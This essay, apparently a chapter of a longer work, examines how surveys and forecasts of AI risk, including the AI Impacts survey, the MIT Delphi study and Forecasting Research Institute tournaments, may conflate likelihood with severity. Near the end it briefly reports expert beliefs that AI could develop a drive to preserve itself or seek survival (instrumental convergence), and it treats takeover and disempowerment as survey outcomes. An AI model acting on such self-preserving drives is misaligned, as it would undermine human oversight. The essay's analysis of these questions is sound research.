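No experiment, with experts or the public, appears to have kept the evidence about an AI risk fixed and varied only its severity. The closest are three experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about problems such as bias and misinformation. The experiments had 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain.

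Participants read five headlines about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ only in content. Participants then rated each kind of outcome.

In their first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely it was that AI would cause each problem "or be capable of causing" it. They later realised that this question might mix likelihood with impact. In the second and third experiments, they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be "if it were to occur", each on a scale from 1 to 10.

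Participants in the third experiment thought existential risks were less likely than immediate ones but rated their impact about the same. The similar impact ratings are odd because the question told participants to assume the outcome had occurred, and a catastrophe for humanity should be far more significant than biased software. In the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, respondents gave existential risks the higher impact rating, even though the question was vaguer.

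Despite the instruction, participants may have given existential risks lower impact ratings because they found those risks hard to believe. They may also have given high ratings to anything important, since the benefits of AI scored about the same. On a ten-point scale, someone who gives misinformation a 9 has little room to show that extinction would be worse.

The headlines about existential risk made participants think AI was more capable of causing such harms, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the second experiment, these headlines appeared to lower the judged impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of ten and raise their judged likelihood by 0.36, the opposite of what we would expect if participants conflated the two. Neither change was significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and both were close to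 zero in the third experiment.

Even a large and consistent effect would have been hard to interpret. A headline warning that AI could escape human control makes the danger sound severe, but it also gives readers a reason to think it could happen. Readers who then raise their estimate of the likelihood may be responding to new evidence rather than to the severity. The orchard experiment avoided this problem.

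## AI surveys that merge likelihood and severity

A survey can mix likelihood with severity even when its respondents distinguish them. This happens when researchers ask a composite question, such as how concerned people are, or turn separate probabilities into a score that hides the difference. Several of the best-known figures on AI risk come from such surveys.

In 2023, the research organisation AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,345 of them rated how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Of these, 86% said the spread of false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, the highest share for any scenario, and 73% said the same of AI that helps dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses.

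Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't show whether a scenario worried people because it seemed likely, disastrous or both.

Open-ended questions about worry have the same problem. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked researchers "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3% of the 3,718 answers concerned existential risk, and the article's title suggests that researchers are not concerned about it. But someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still name misinformation, because they see it every day. The 3% figure is therefore compatible with the AI Impacts survey, in which the median researcher put the chance of extinction or something comparable at 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

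### Extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"

Those estimates come from three versions of a question about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw one version, chosen at random.

| Cause named in the question | Time limit | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
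| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explains the wording in a later article, *FAQ*. She wanted to include outcomes that would effectively end humanity even if some people survived. She says it isn't clear how much of the probability respondents assigned to literal extinction, but that some evidence suggests the share is low, including comments in which some respondents wrote about other outcomes.

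The share of the probability assigned to extinction greatly affects the expected severity. A researcher who gives extinction a 0.5% chance and disempowerment 4.5% would answer 5%, and so would one who gives extinction the full 5%. With a world population of eight billion, the first researcher's estimate implies 40 million expected deaths from extinction and the second's implies 400 million. Grace warns that simplifying such results to "risk of extinction" can be misleading.

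The phrase "similarly permanent and severe" also makes the likelihood estimate depend on a judgment of severity. Suppose two researchers agree that there is a 1% chance of extinction and a 10% chance that people will live comfortably in a world where AI makes every important decision. If one thinks such a world would be about as bad as extinction, she should answer 11%, while the other, who thinks it would be tolerable, should answer 1%. Their answers differ only because they disagree about severity, and neither has confused it with likelihood.

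The wording also affected answers in another way. The mean answer was higher for the second version than for the first, when it should have been the same or lower, because any extinction caused by people's inability to control AI is also caused by AI advances. Given the spread of the answers, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time, and the 2022 survey found a gap in the same direction. Severity can't explain the gap, because the outcome was the same in both versions. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. Some respondents may also have taken the inability to control AI as given and estimated only the chance that it would lead to extinction.

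### "Likely impact (severity)"

The World Economic Forum surveys academics, business leaders and officials for its annual report on global risks, which include harm from AI. It used to ask about likelihood and impact separately, on scales from 1 to 5. The Forum's *Global Risks Report 2022* describes a redesign for the survey of September and October 2021, in which respondents chose nine of 37 risks and ranked them by severity. "Most severe" meant the potential to do the most damage worldwide within ten years. The Forum said that ranking would allow people to answer "with more confidence", which supports ranking risks instead of rating them but doesn't justify dropping the question about likelihood.

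The World Economic Forum has since returned to ratings. Its latest survey, reported in the *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), asked people to rate the "likely impact (severity)" of 33 risks from 1 to 7, over both two and ten years. At least 1,105 people rated one or more of the risks, and the Forum ranks the risks by their average scores.

As in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey, the wording leaves unclear whether respondents should allow for likelihood. Suppose a respondent thinks a risk has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, rated 7, and a 90% chance of doing almost no harm, rated 1. The most likely impact is 1, the probability-weighted average is 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.6, and the impact if the disaster happens is 7. The Forum's earlier wording, "potential" damage, is closer to the last of these, so scores from different years may not measure the same thing.

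This ambiguity makes AI's scores particularly hard to interpret. If AI scores higher over ten years than over two, respondents may expect harm from AI to become more likely or more severe.

A later part of the survey asks how the world should reduce the "most severe" risks, meaning those that scored 6 or 7 over ten years. A respondent who gives a potential catastrophe a low score because it is unlikely therefore excludes it from this question.

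One other question in the survey is about likelihood alone. Respondents choose the one risk they think is most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, so the results rank the risks but don't give a probability for each.

### A probability for each level of harm

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study, which has a much better design. Experts in a Delphi study answer anonymously over several rounds and see each other's answers and reasons between rounds. A team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks, from unfair discrimination to AI with dangerous capabilities. Each expert gave probabilities only for risks within their own expertise, so the number of experts assessing each risk ranged from 34 to 163.

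MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, asked experts how likely each risk was to cause each of five levels of harm by 2030. The experts divided 100 points among the levels, once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which organisations and governments add no new AI-specific safeguards, and once for a scenario with "pragmatic" safeguards. The levels covered ten types of harm, three of which appear below.

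| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
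| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

Under business as usual, respondents gave 18 of the 24 risks an average probability of at least 10% of causing catastrophic harm. With pragmatic safeguards, five risks were still at or above 10%.

This design avoids several problems with the earlier surveys. Every estimate has the same deadline and a stated scenario. Because the table fixes what each level means, experts who think a harm is unlikely can't express that by rating it as less severe. They also don't have to decide whether "fraud" means one stolen pension or a banking crisis, because they can give each a probability. A reader can add up the points for a given level and all higher levels to get an exceedance probability, such as the chance of severe harm or worse.

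However, dread can still raise the probability that respondents give the worst level when a survey asks for a whole distribution. They just have to take the extra points from another level.

### What an average of 3.49 means

The study's ranking of the "most severe" risks discards much of this information. For each risk, the researchers multiplied each level's number by its probability and added up the results:

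score = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + 4 × p₄ + 5 × p₅

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives an example in which the five severity levels have probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%, for a score of 2.55. But a risk with a 61.25% chance of negligible harm and a 38.75% chance of catastrophe also scores 2.55, although catastrophe is almost eight times as likely as in the example.

The score weights every step up the scale equally, so a move from negligible to minor harm counts as much as one from severe to catastrophic. In dollar terms, however, each level is roughly a hundred times the one below it, and the last step is even larger. If a typical severe harm costs $1 billion and a typical catastrophe costs $1 trillion, the expected harm is about $50 billion in the first example and $388 billion in the second.

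The score also doesn't measure severity alone, because it rises when harm becomes more likely, even if the harm itself is no worse. Despite the name "expected severity," it doesn't measure expected harm either, because the numbers from 1 to 5 are not amounts of harm.

The table shows the five risks with the highest scores under business as usual. The last column is the average level of harm if no catastrophe occurs, calculated from the published averages.

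| Risk | Score | Probability of catastrophe | Average level otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 3.08 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 3.19 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 3.09 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 3.13 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 3.21 |

False information scores almost as high as weapons and cyberattacks, even though the experts thought weapons and cyberattacks were over one and a half times as likely to cause a catastrophe. The scores are close because the experts expected false information to do slightly more harm if there is no catastrophe. A government that wants to prevent mass death should care much more about the difference in the probability of catastrophe than about the similarity in scores. That difference is uncertain because the 95% intervals overlap, at 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks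 and 8.9% to 18.1% for false information.

### One distribution on two axes

MIT also publishes the results as a chart that looks like a risk matrix. The horizontal axis shows the score, and the vertical axis shows the probability of "substantial" harm or worse. MIT's *Severity × Likelihood Scatterplot* describes points further up and to the right as "both more severe and more likely".

The axes are not independent, because both come from the same five probabilities. Let G₂ be the probability of minor harm or worse, G₃ the probability of substantial harm or worse, and so on up to G₅, the probability of catastrophe. The score can then be written as:

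score = 1 + G₂ + G₃ + G₄ + G₅

In MIT's example this is 1 + 0.80 + 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 2.55, as before. The vertical axis is G₃, which is also one of the four probabilities summed on the horizontal axis. If the four probabilities varied equally but independently, the two axes would still have a correlation of 0.5. But the probabilities tend to rise together, because a severe harm also counts as a substantial one.

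This also limits where a risk can appear. If G₃, the probability of substantial harm, is y, the score must lie between 1 + 2y and 2 + 3y. A risk with a 10% probability of substantial harm therefore can't score above 2.3, and one with a 90% probability can't score below 2.8.

A risk with a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 90% chance of doing nothing would score only 1.4 and appear near the bottom left of MIT's chart, where it looks both unlikely and mild. An ordinary risk matrix would show it as unlikely but extremely severe. A risk that was certain to cost the world $2 million would score 3 and appear at the top of MIT's chart.

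The calculation behind the chart would produce a correlation whatever the experts believed, so the chart can't show that experts think the most likely AI harms are also the worst, or that they confuse likelihood with severity. A reader could draw either conclusion by mistaking the chart for two separate sets of ratings.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The probabilities of catastrophe don't depend on the scoring system. They are high partly because many different outcomes count as a catastrophe. When a risk could cause several types of harm, MIT FutureTech told experts to use whichever type reached the highest level, so a catastrophe is any outcome that reaches level 5 for at least one of the ten types. If each type had a 1% chance of reaching level 5, the chance that at least one did would be between 1%, if all ten always reached it together, and 10%, if no two ever did. If the types were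 independent, it would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%.

The types of harm are also hard to compare. The scale treats a $100 billion loss as equal to a million deaths, or $100,000 per death, whereas regulators in rich countries usually value a life in the millions. On this scale, the $243 billion blackout in the Lloyd's scenario would be a catastrophe even if it killed very few people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges the problem and suggests that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

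Some experts reached the catastrophic level by adding up ordinary losses. One wrote that AI-enabled financial scams already exceed "the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year", which is $100 billion spread over the study's five years. Another pointed out that a million software engineers on $100,000 salaries losing a year of work would count as catastrophic, even in a future where AI benefited society overall. Other experts had sudden disasters in mind, such as an engineered virus escaping from a laboratory. A single average combines all these answers, so a 15% chance of catastrophe could refer to mass death or to fraud becoming somewhat more expensive.

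The researchers originally set the financial threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some AI-related harms may already cost more than that each year. They did not raise the upper limit for severe harm, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level. One expert asked which level to choose. Anyone who counted such a loss as catastrophic would have given a higher estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

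### Dividing the points evenly

The number of levels may also have affected the results. People with no firm view tend to give each category close to an equal share of the probability, so their answers depend on how the question divides the possibilities. Psychologists call this partition dependence. With five levels, an equal share is 20%, far more than most people would give a catastrophe if asked about it alone.

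Suppose a share w of the experts divide their points evenly, and the others report an average belief of b. The average probability of catastrophe will be:

reported average = 0.2w + (1 − w)b

If a quarter of the experts divide their points evenly among the five levels, the average for the catastrophic level will be at least 5%, even if everyone else thinks a catastrophe is impossible. If the researchers had split that level in two, say at ten million deaths, the same experts would have given the two parts a third of their points in total, and the minimum would have risen to 8.3%.

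The results offer slight evidence of such a minimum. All 24 risks received at least a 5% probability of catastrophe, even with pragmatic safeguards. One of these risks was harm to AI systems themselves, which none of the ten types of harm covered directly and several experts found hard to rate. One expert was more than 99.999% sure that this risk did not exist. But some experts had substantive reasons for a higher figure, such as the possibility that AI systems could suffer on an enormous scale.

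The AI Impacts survey offers another hint. It also asked respondents to assume that machines could one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100% between five kinds of long-run outcome, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for the worst outcome was 9%, well below the 16.2% respondents gave when asked directly about AI causing extinction or disempowerment. Assuming very advanced AI should, if anything, have made the worst outcome seem more likely.

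Partition dependence could explain this gap. Someone with no firm view might answer 50% to a direct question, which has two possible outcomes, but 20% to a question with five. If about 24% of respondents answered this way and the rest had an average belief of 5.5%, the two means would be about 16.2% and 9%. The gap could also come from other differences in the questions' wording, or because a question that lists good outcomes may remind people that AI could turn out well. Both medians were 5%, so whatever caused the gap did not affect the typical respondent much.

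Preset answer ranges could have a similar effect. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) put the AI Impacts question to people attending a talk at Harvard about whether AI will kill everyone. Respondents chose from seven ranges, only one of which was below 5%. Before the talk, the median among the 89 people who completed both surveys was the middle range, 40–60%. Respondents had chosen to attend the talk and were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so the ranges probably explain only part of the difference from AI researchers. But the ranges do distort low answers, because Kestin and Soares counted everyone in the lowest range as 2.5%, including anyone who thought the chance was one in a million.

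Partition dependence, the pull towards giving each level an equal share, can't fully explain the Delphi study's results. With five levels, it can't raise an average above 20%, yet dangerous capabilities reached 21.5%. It would also narrow the gap between weapons and false information rather than create it. If a quarter of the experts had divided their points evenly in both cases, the others' averages would have been 21.3% for weapons and cyberattacks and 10.4% for false information, so they would have rated catastrophe twice as likely from weapons, instead of 1.6 times. The experts also had three rounds to reconsider, which may have made evenly divided answers less common. Researchers could measure the effect by giving half the experts five levels and the other half a version with the catastrophic level split in two.

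### Who answered, and how to read the averages

The researchers describe their figures as summaries of expert belief, not measured frequencies, and use 10% only as a convenient point of comparison. They note that small changes to the definitions could move a risk above or below 10%.

They also give reasons to think their panel might be unusually worried. People who volunteer for surveys of AI risk may be more concerned than other experts, and those who specialise in a risk may be especially concerned about it. The panel members are experts in AI, not forecasting, and specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The study's figures are far above the 0.01–0.35% by 2030 that it cites from forecasting tournaments, although the tournaments defined catastrophe much more strictly.

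The averages also hide sharp disagreement about the worst outcomes. If four experts say 5% and a fifth says 85%, the average is 21%, which isn't close to any of their estimates.

Another mistake would be to combine the 18 risks as if they were independent. If each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The researchers did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn against inferring that it is high, because the catastrophes are likely to be correlated. Several of the risks also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the same disasters account for most of the probability in every category, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be little more than the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone.

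### When concern and severity disagree

The Delphi study also included a composite question. All 272 experts saw the full list of risks and chose up to three that they were most concerned would cause harm by 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Competitive dynamics and false information were in the top five by score but not by concern. Overreliance on AI was eighth by concern but twentieth by score.

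*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests two explanations. Some risks may have come to mind more easily for people outside the relevant field, since everyone answered this question but only specialists gave probabilities. Or the experts may have cared about things that the severity scale doesn't capture.

The experts' comments support the second explanation. Although one expert weighed likelihood against scale, much as a risk analyst would, another deliberately left out highly probable risks that they expected governments and companies to control, and chose overreliance partly because it would be so hard to reverse. A third chose the loss of human agency because they expected society to neglect it. A risk can therefore rank highly for concern because it is hard to reverse or neglected, even if experts think it is neither the most likely nor the most severe.

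## What confusing the two would do to estimates of catastrophic AI risk

If experts have already raised their probability estimates for hazards because those hazards are severe, calculating expected harm from those estimates counts severity more than once and can rank hazards incorrectly.

Suppose p is the probability that the evidence supports, S is the harm if the event occurs, and S₀ is a level of harm at which an expert's estimates are accurate. A severity effect might then work like this:

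reported probability = p × (S / S₀)^a

The exponent a measures the strength of the effect. If a is 0, severity makes no difference. If a is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in harm multiplies the reported probability by ten. An analyst who multiplies the reported probability by the harm gets:

reported probability × S = p × S^(1 + a) / S₀^a

S₀ is the same for every hazard, so the analyst ranks hazards by p × S^(1 + a) instead of p × S. If a is 0.5, a hazard that does ten times the harm gets about 32 times the weight.

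The table shows the calculation for two invented hazards, with S₀ set to 1,000 units of harm and a set to 0.5. The last two rows add a second error, explained below.

| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| True probability | 10% | 0.5% |
| True harm | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| True expected harm | 100 | 50 |
| Reported probability | 10% | 1.58% |
| Reported probability × true harm | 100 | 158 |
| Judged harm | 1,000 | 5,493 |
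| Reported probability × judged harm | 100 | 87 |

Hazard A's actual expected harm is twice hazard B's, but the severity effect makes B's look much larger. Since B does ten times as much harm as A if it occurs, the order flips once 10^a exceeds 2, which happens when a passes 0.30.

The formula is only an illustration. It can give probabilities above 100% for events that are both likely and severe, although applying the multiplier to odds would fix that. The orchard experiments also can't provide a value for *a*, because nobody can say how many times worse a poisoned child is than a sour apple.

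Even a small value of *a* would matter for AI, because the possible harms differ so much in size. Extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people as a disaster with a million deaths. If each tenfold increase in harm raised the reported probability by just 26% (*a* = 0.1), experts would still overstate the probability of extinction about 2.5 times relative to that of the smaller disaster.

### When two errors cancel

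Suppose the expert also makes the opposite mistake and thinks improbable harms would be less bad, so she multiplies each harm by (p / 0.10)^0.2. This leaves hazard A unchanged, because its probability is 10%, but it cuts B's harm to 5,493. B's product falls to 87, and A ranks first again.

The ranking is now right even though the expert has overstated B's probability threefold and put its harm at little more than half the true figure. But a correct ranking doesn't help anyone who needs only the probability or only the harm. A regulator that forbids anything with more than a 1% chance of disaster would forbid B by mistake, and a hospital relying on the harm estimate would prepare for far too few casualties.

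The ranking also comes out right by luck, because this requires B's harm to shrink in line with the true probability of 0.5%. If it shrinks in line with the 1.58% that the expert reports, B's product is 109 and B stays in first place. A sensible-looking ranking is therefore weak evidence that the ratings behind it are sound.

Surveys that fix severity with a threshold, such as the Delphi study, prevent the second error, but then nothing offsets an inflated probability.

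Inflation of this kind makes extreme outcomes look more likely than they are. Suppose the true probability of at least T deaths is proportional to 1 / T^k, and the severity effect inflates it in proportion to T^a. The reported probability is then proportional to 1 / T^(k − a), which falls more slowly as T rises. If k is 0.5, a disaster that kills at least 800 million people is about 28 times less likely than one that kills at least a million. With a at 0.2, it would seem only about seven times less likely. If a were larger than k, people would rate at least 800 million deaths as more likely than at least one million, which is impossible. Anyone who answered both questions together would probably notice the contradiction, so asking about several thresholds at once may limit the distortion.

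### The 2022 tournament

The best-known forecasts of this kind come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and experts in various risks. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for good reasoning. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

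| Group and deadline | AI catastrophe | AI extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 1% |
| Superforecasters, 2050 | 0.73% | 0.03% | 4% |
| Superforecasters, 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI experts, 2030 | 0.35% | 0.02% | 6% |
| AI experts, 2050 | 5% | 1.1% | 22% |
| AI experts, 2100 | 12% | 3% | 25% |

A catastrophe here means more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people are left. The forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, since participants stopped updating them a month before ChatGPT's release.

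Nearly every extinction would also count as a catastrophe, so for a consistent forecaster, the ratio in the last column is the chance that a catastrophe, if it happens, kills almost everyone. Dividing one group median by another only approximates this chance, but the result suggests that AI experts put it at about one in four by 2100.

We can't tell from that share whether there is a severity effect, even if it looks suspiciously high. Extinction kills ten times as many people as the smallest catastrophe, so under the formula above, the effect would multiply the share by 10^a. A reported share of 25% fits either a true share of 25% with no severity effect or a true share of 8% with a = 0.5. To tell them apart, we would need to know how often AI catastrophes really lead to extinction, and no AI catastrophe has happened yet.

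Comparing AI with nuclear war helps a little in judging whether dread of extinction inflates the estimates. For nuclear war by 2100, the superforecasters gave a 4% chance of catastrophe and a 0.074% chance of extinction, so extinction made up just under 2% of the catastrophe risk. Dread should raise that share about as much for nuclear war as for AI, so it doesn't explain why the AI share is almost ten times larger. The forecasters may have thought that a nuclear war would leave survivors, whereas an AI system might go after them. Some teams doubted that an AI would do so, arguing that millions of people live in remote places and it would have little reason to make the effort to kill them.

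A modest severity effect could still change whether AI or nuclear war ranks first by expected deaths. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. If every catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly 800 million people and extinction kills eight billion, their median estimates imply 44 million expected deaths from AI and 37 million from nuclear war. If dread had inflated both extinction estimates to one and a half times their correct values, correcting them would put nuclear war very slightly ahead. Inflation of that size would require a to be only about 0.18.

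When the organisers asked how to spend an extra $10,000 on reducing such risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. But when they asked at the end of the tournament how to divide $50 billion in a world that was not yet spending anything on these risks, the superforecasters gave more to nuclear risk. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded.

### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel's latest forecasts of catastrophe, from May and June 2026, use the same threshold of 10% of humanity dying within five years. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares these forecasts with those of four leading AI models.

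| Median probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts' overall figures for 2050 and 2100 are less than half those of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament. The two groups contained different people and answered under different conditions, so the difference doesn't show that individual experts have become less worried.

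A catastrophe is equally terrible whether AI progress is slow or rapid. The fivefold difference between experts' probability estimates for the two scenarios by 2100 must therefore come from what they believe about AI's capabilities. Confusing severity with likelihood could still have raised both estimates by the same factor.

The panel expected rapid progress to bring more benefit as well as more harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which covers the panel's next survey, the median expert predicted an American life expectancy of 95 in 2100 if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. If experts were relying on a general like or dislike of AI, as the affect heuristic suggests, they would tend to expect more of one and less of the other.

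The panel also estimated the chance that AI would cause a single event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The experts' median falls from 62% at the 50-death threshold to 2% at 800 million deaths. If the 62% is accurate and a severity effect begins at 50 deaths, the 2% would be about five times too high even with *a* = 0.1. The survey does not confirm or rule out such an effect.

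The AI models' forecasts are hardly a neutral benchmark. Their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. A model might give a high figure without anything like fear, but it has learned from human writing and may have picked up the same confusion of likelihood with severity.

### Why AI experts give higher figures than superforecasters

In 2022, the median AI expert's estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was about eight times the median superforecaster's. Confusing likelihood with severity could explain this gap if the experts were more prone to it, perhaps because they spend more time thinking about how AI could go wrong.

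If experts confuse severity with likelihood more than superforecasters do, the gap between the two groups' estimates should widen as the outcome gets worse. In the forecasts for 2100, the experts' figure was 5.6 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and 7.9 times for extinction, so the gap widened by a factor of 1.4. But extinction is just as bad in 2030 as in 2100, so a constant severity effect should widen the gap by the same factor at every date. In the forecasts for 2030 and 2050, it widened by a factor of more than five. These ratios are rough, because the expert group was small and the probabilities were tiny, but they suggest that something besides severity is involved.

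In the 2026 survey, superforecasters gave a higher probability than experts did for the event with at least 50 deaths. This is consistent with experts giving higher figures only when an outcome is dreadful enough, but it is equally consistent with the two groups disagreeing about whether AI could ever kill on a vast scale.

Much of the disagreement seems to be about when powerful AI will arrive. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour, or would transform the economy as profoundly. Among those who answered, the median superforecaster's probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median AI expert's rose from 2% to 6%. When the deadline was extended to 2200 under the same assumption, the medians were 3% for superforecasters and 7% for AI experts. The gap between the groups therefore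 shrank from about ninefold to just over twofold. We would not expect this if the groups disagreed only because of confusion between likelihood and severity, since the outcome was extinction in every case.

AI experts also disagree about what AI is. Field (2025) surveyed 111 of them for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two clusters of belief. One is that AI is a controllable tool that people can always switch off, and the other is that AI is an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself. Someone who holds the first view has good reason to think catastrophe unlikely, whatever they feel about it.

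In Field's survey, the experts who were least concerned about AI risk also knew least about safety research. Across the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as their own survival. Some experts may give low estimates of risk because they don't know such arguments. But the cause could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because only about one in ten of the people contacted took part.

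Superforecasters may lack relevant knowledge too. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, while AI experts came closer. This supports giving more weight to the experts' forecasts of AI capabilities, though someone can predict capabilities well and still misjudge the chance that they lead to disaster.

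The tournament provides some contrary evidence. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 for decades, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that superforecasters in the top fifth at this task put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while those in the bottom fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

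For AI extinction alone, Hadshar reports medians of 0.24% for the top fifth of AI experts and 0.088% for the top fifth of superforecasters. The gap is less than threefold, but the top fifth of AI experts was five people. The scoring also penalises people with unusual views who assume that others share them, even if they are right. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that people strongly concerned about AI did overestimate other participants' long-range forecasts.

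Those same people made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong.

Selection is another possible explanation. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to make a career of studying it, and may also be more likely to think it could destroy the world. Selection probably also helps explain why the Harvard audience surveyed by Kestin and Soares gave much higher estimates than AI researchers did.

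### Five per cent or one in 15 million

The format in which people are asked to answer can affect their estimates far more than severity did in any of the severity experiments. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5%. When they asked for it as "1 in" some number and gave examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million.

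The first answer is 750,000 times the second, although the outcome was identical, so severity can't explain the difference. People answering in percentages may avoid long strings of zeros, and the examples may have led the other group to give very small numbers. The organisers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

The experts and superforecasters in the tournament answered in the same format, so format alone can't explain the gap between their estimates. Format could explain part of the gap if superforecasters are more comfortable with probabilities far below 1%. And if the same experts could give estimates many times lower in another format, a high estimate by itself is poor evidence of dread.

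### Whether governments should use these probabilities

The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that estimates of AI extinction risk are guesses, because there are no comparable past cases and no reliable theory to base them on. Insurers, by contrast, can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and scientists can estimate the risk from a huge asteroid using thousands of smaller impacts and the physics involved. In the tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

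Checking a forecaster's track record doesn't solve the problem. The essay compares a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event with one who is equally good but never gives a probability below 1%. To be 95% sure that the first would get a better score, an evaluator would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. If dread raised an expert's estimates of rare disasters from one in a million to 1%, no realistic track record would be long enough to reveal the error.

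The essay also says that scoring rules encourage inflated estimates, because a common rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that happens. It concludes that an uncertain forecaster should report the higher end of their range. That conclusion is too strong, because the rule rewards forecasters for reporting the mean of their belief, as a footnote in the essay acknowledges. The mean can be well above the median when a belief has a long upper tail, but it is the right number for decisions like the farmer's about the fence.

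The essay is mainly concerned with what governments might do with the numbers. In a population of eight billion, an error of a tenth of a percentage point in the probability of extinction changes the expected death toll by eight million. A government could use such a figure to justify halting AI development, and the essay argues that restrictions on people's freedom must be justified in a way the public can examine. It recommends policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

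*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that rough and disputed probabilities are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is also a choice. It compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers also lacked large statistical trials when they warned against the launch. A common objection is that, by this reasoning, even a tiny chance of a big enough disaster would rule out almost any action. The paper answers that the probabilities people give for AI disaster are far from tiny, but this does not address the critics, who doubt those probabilities.

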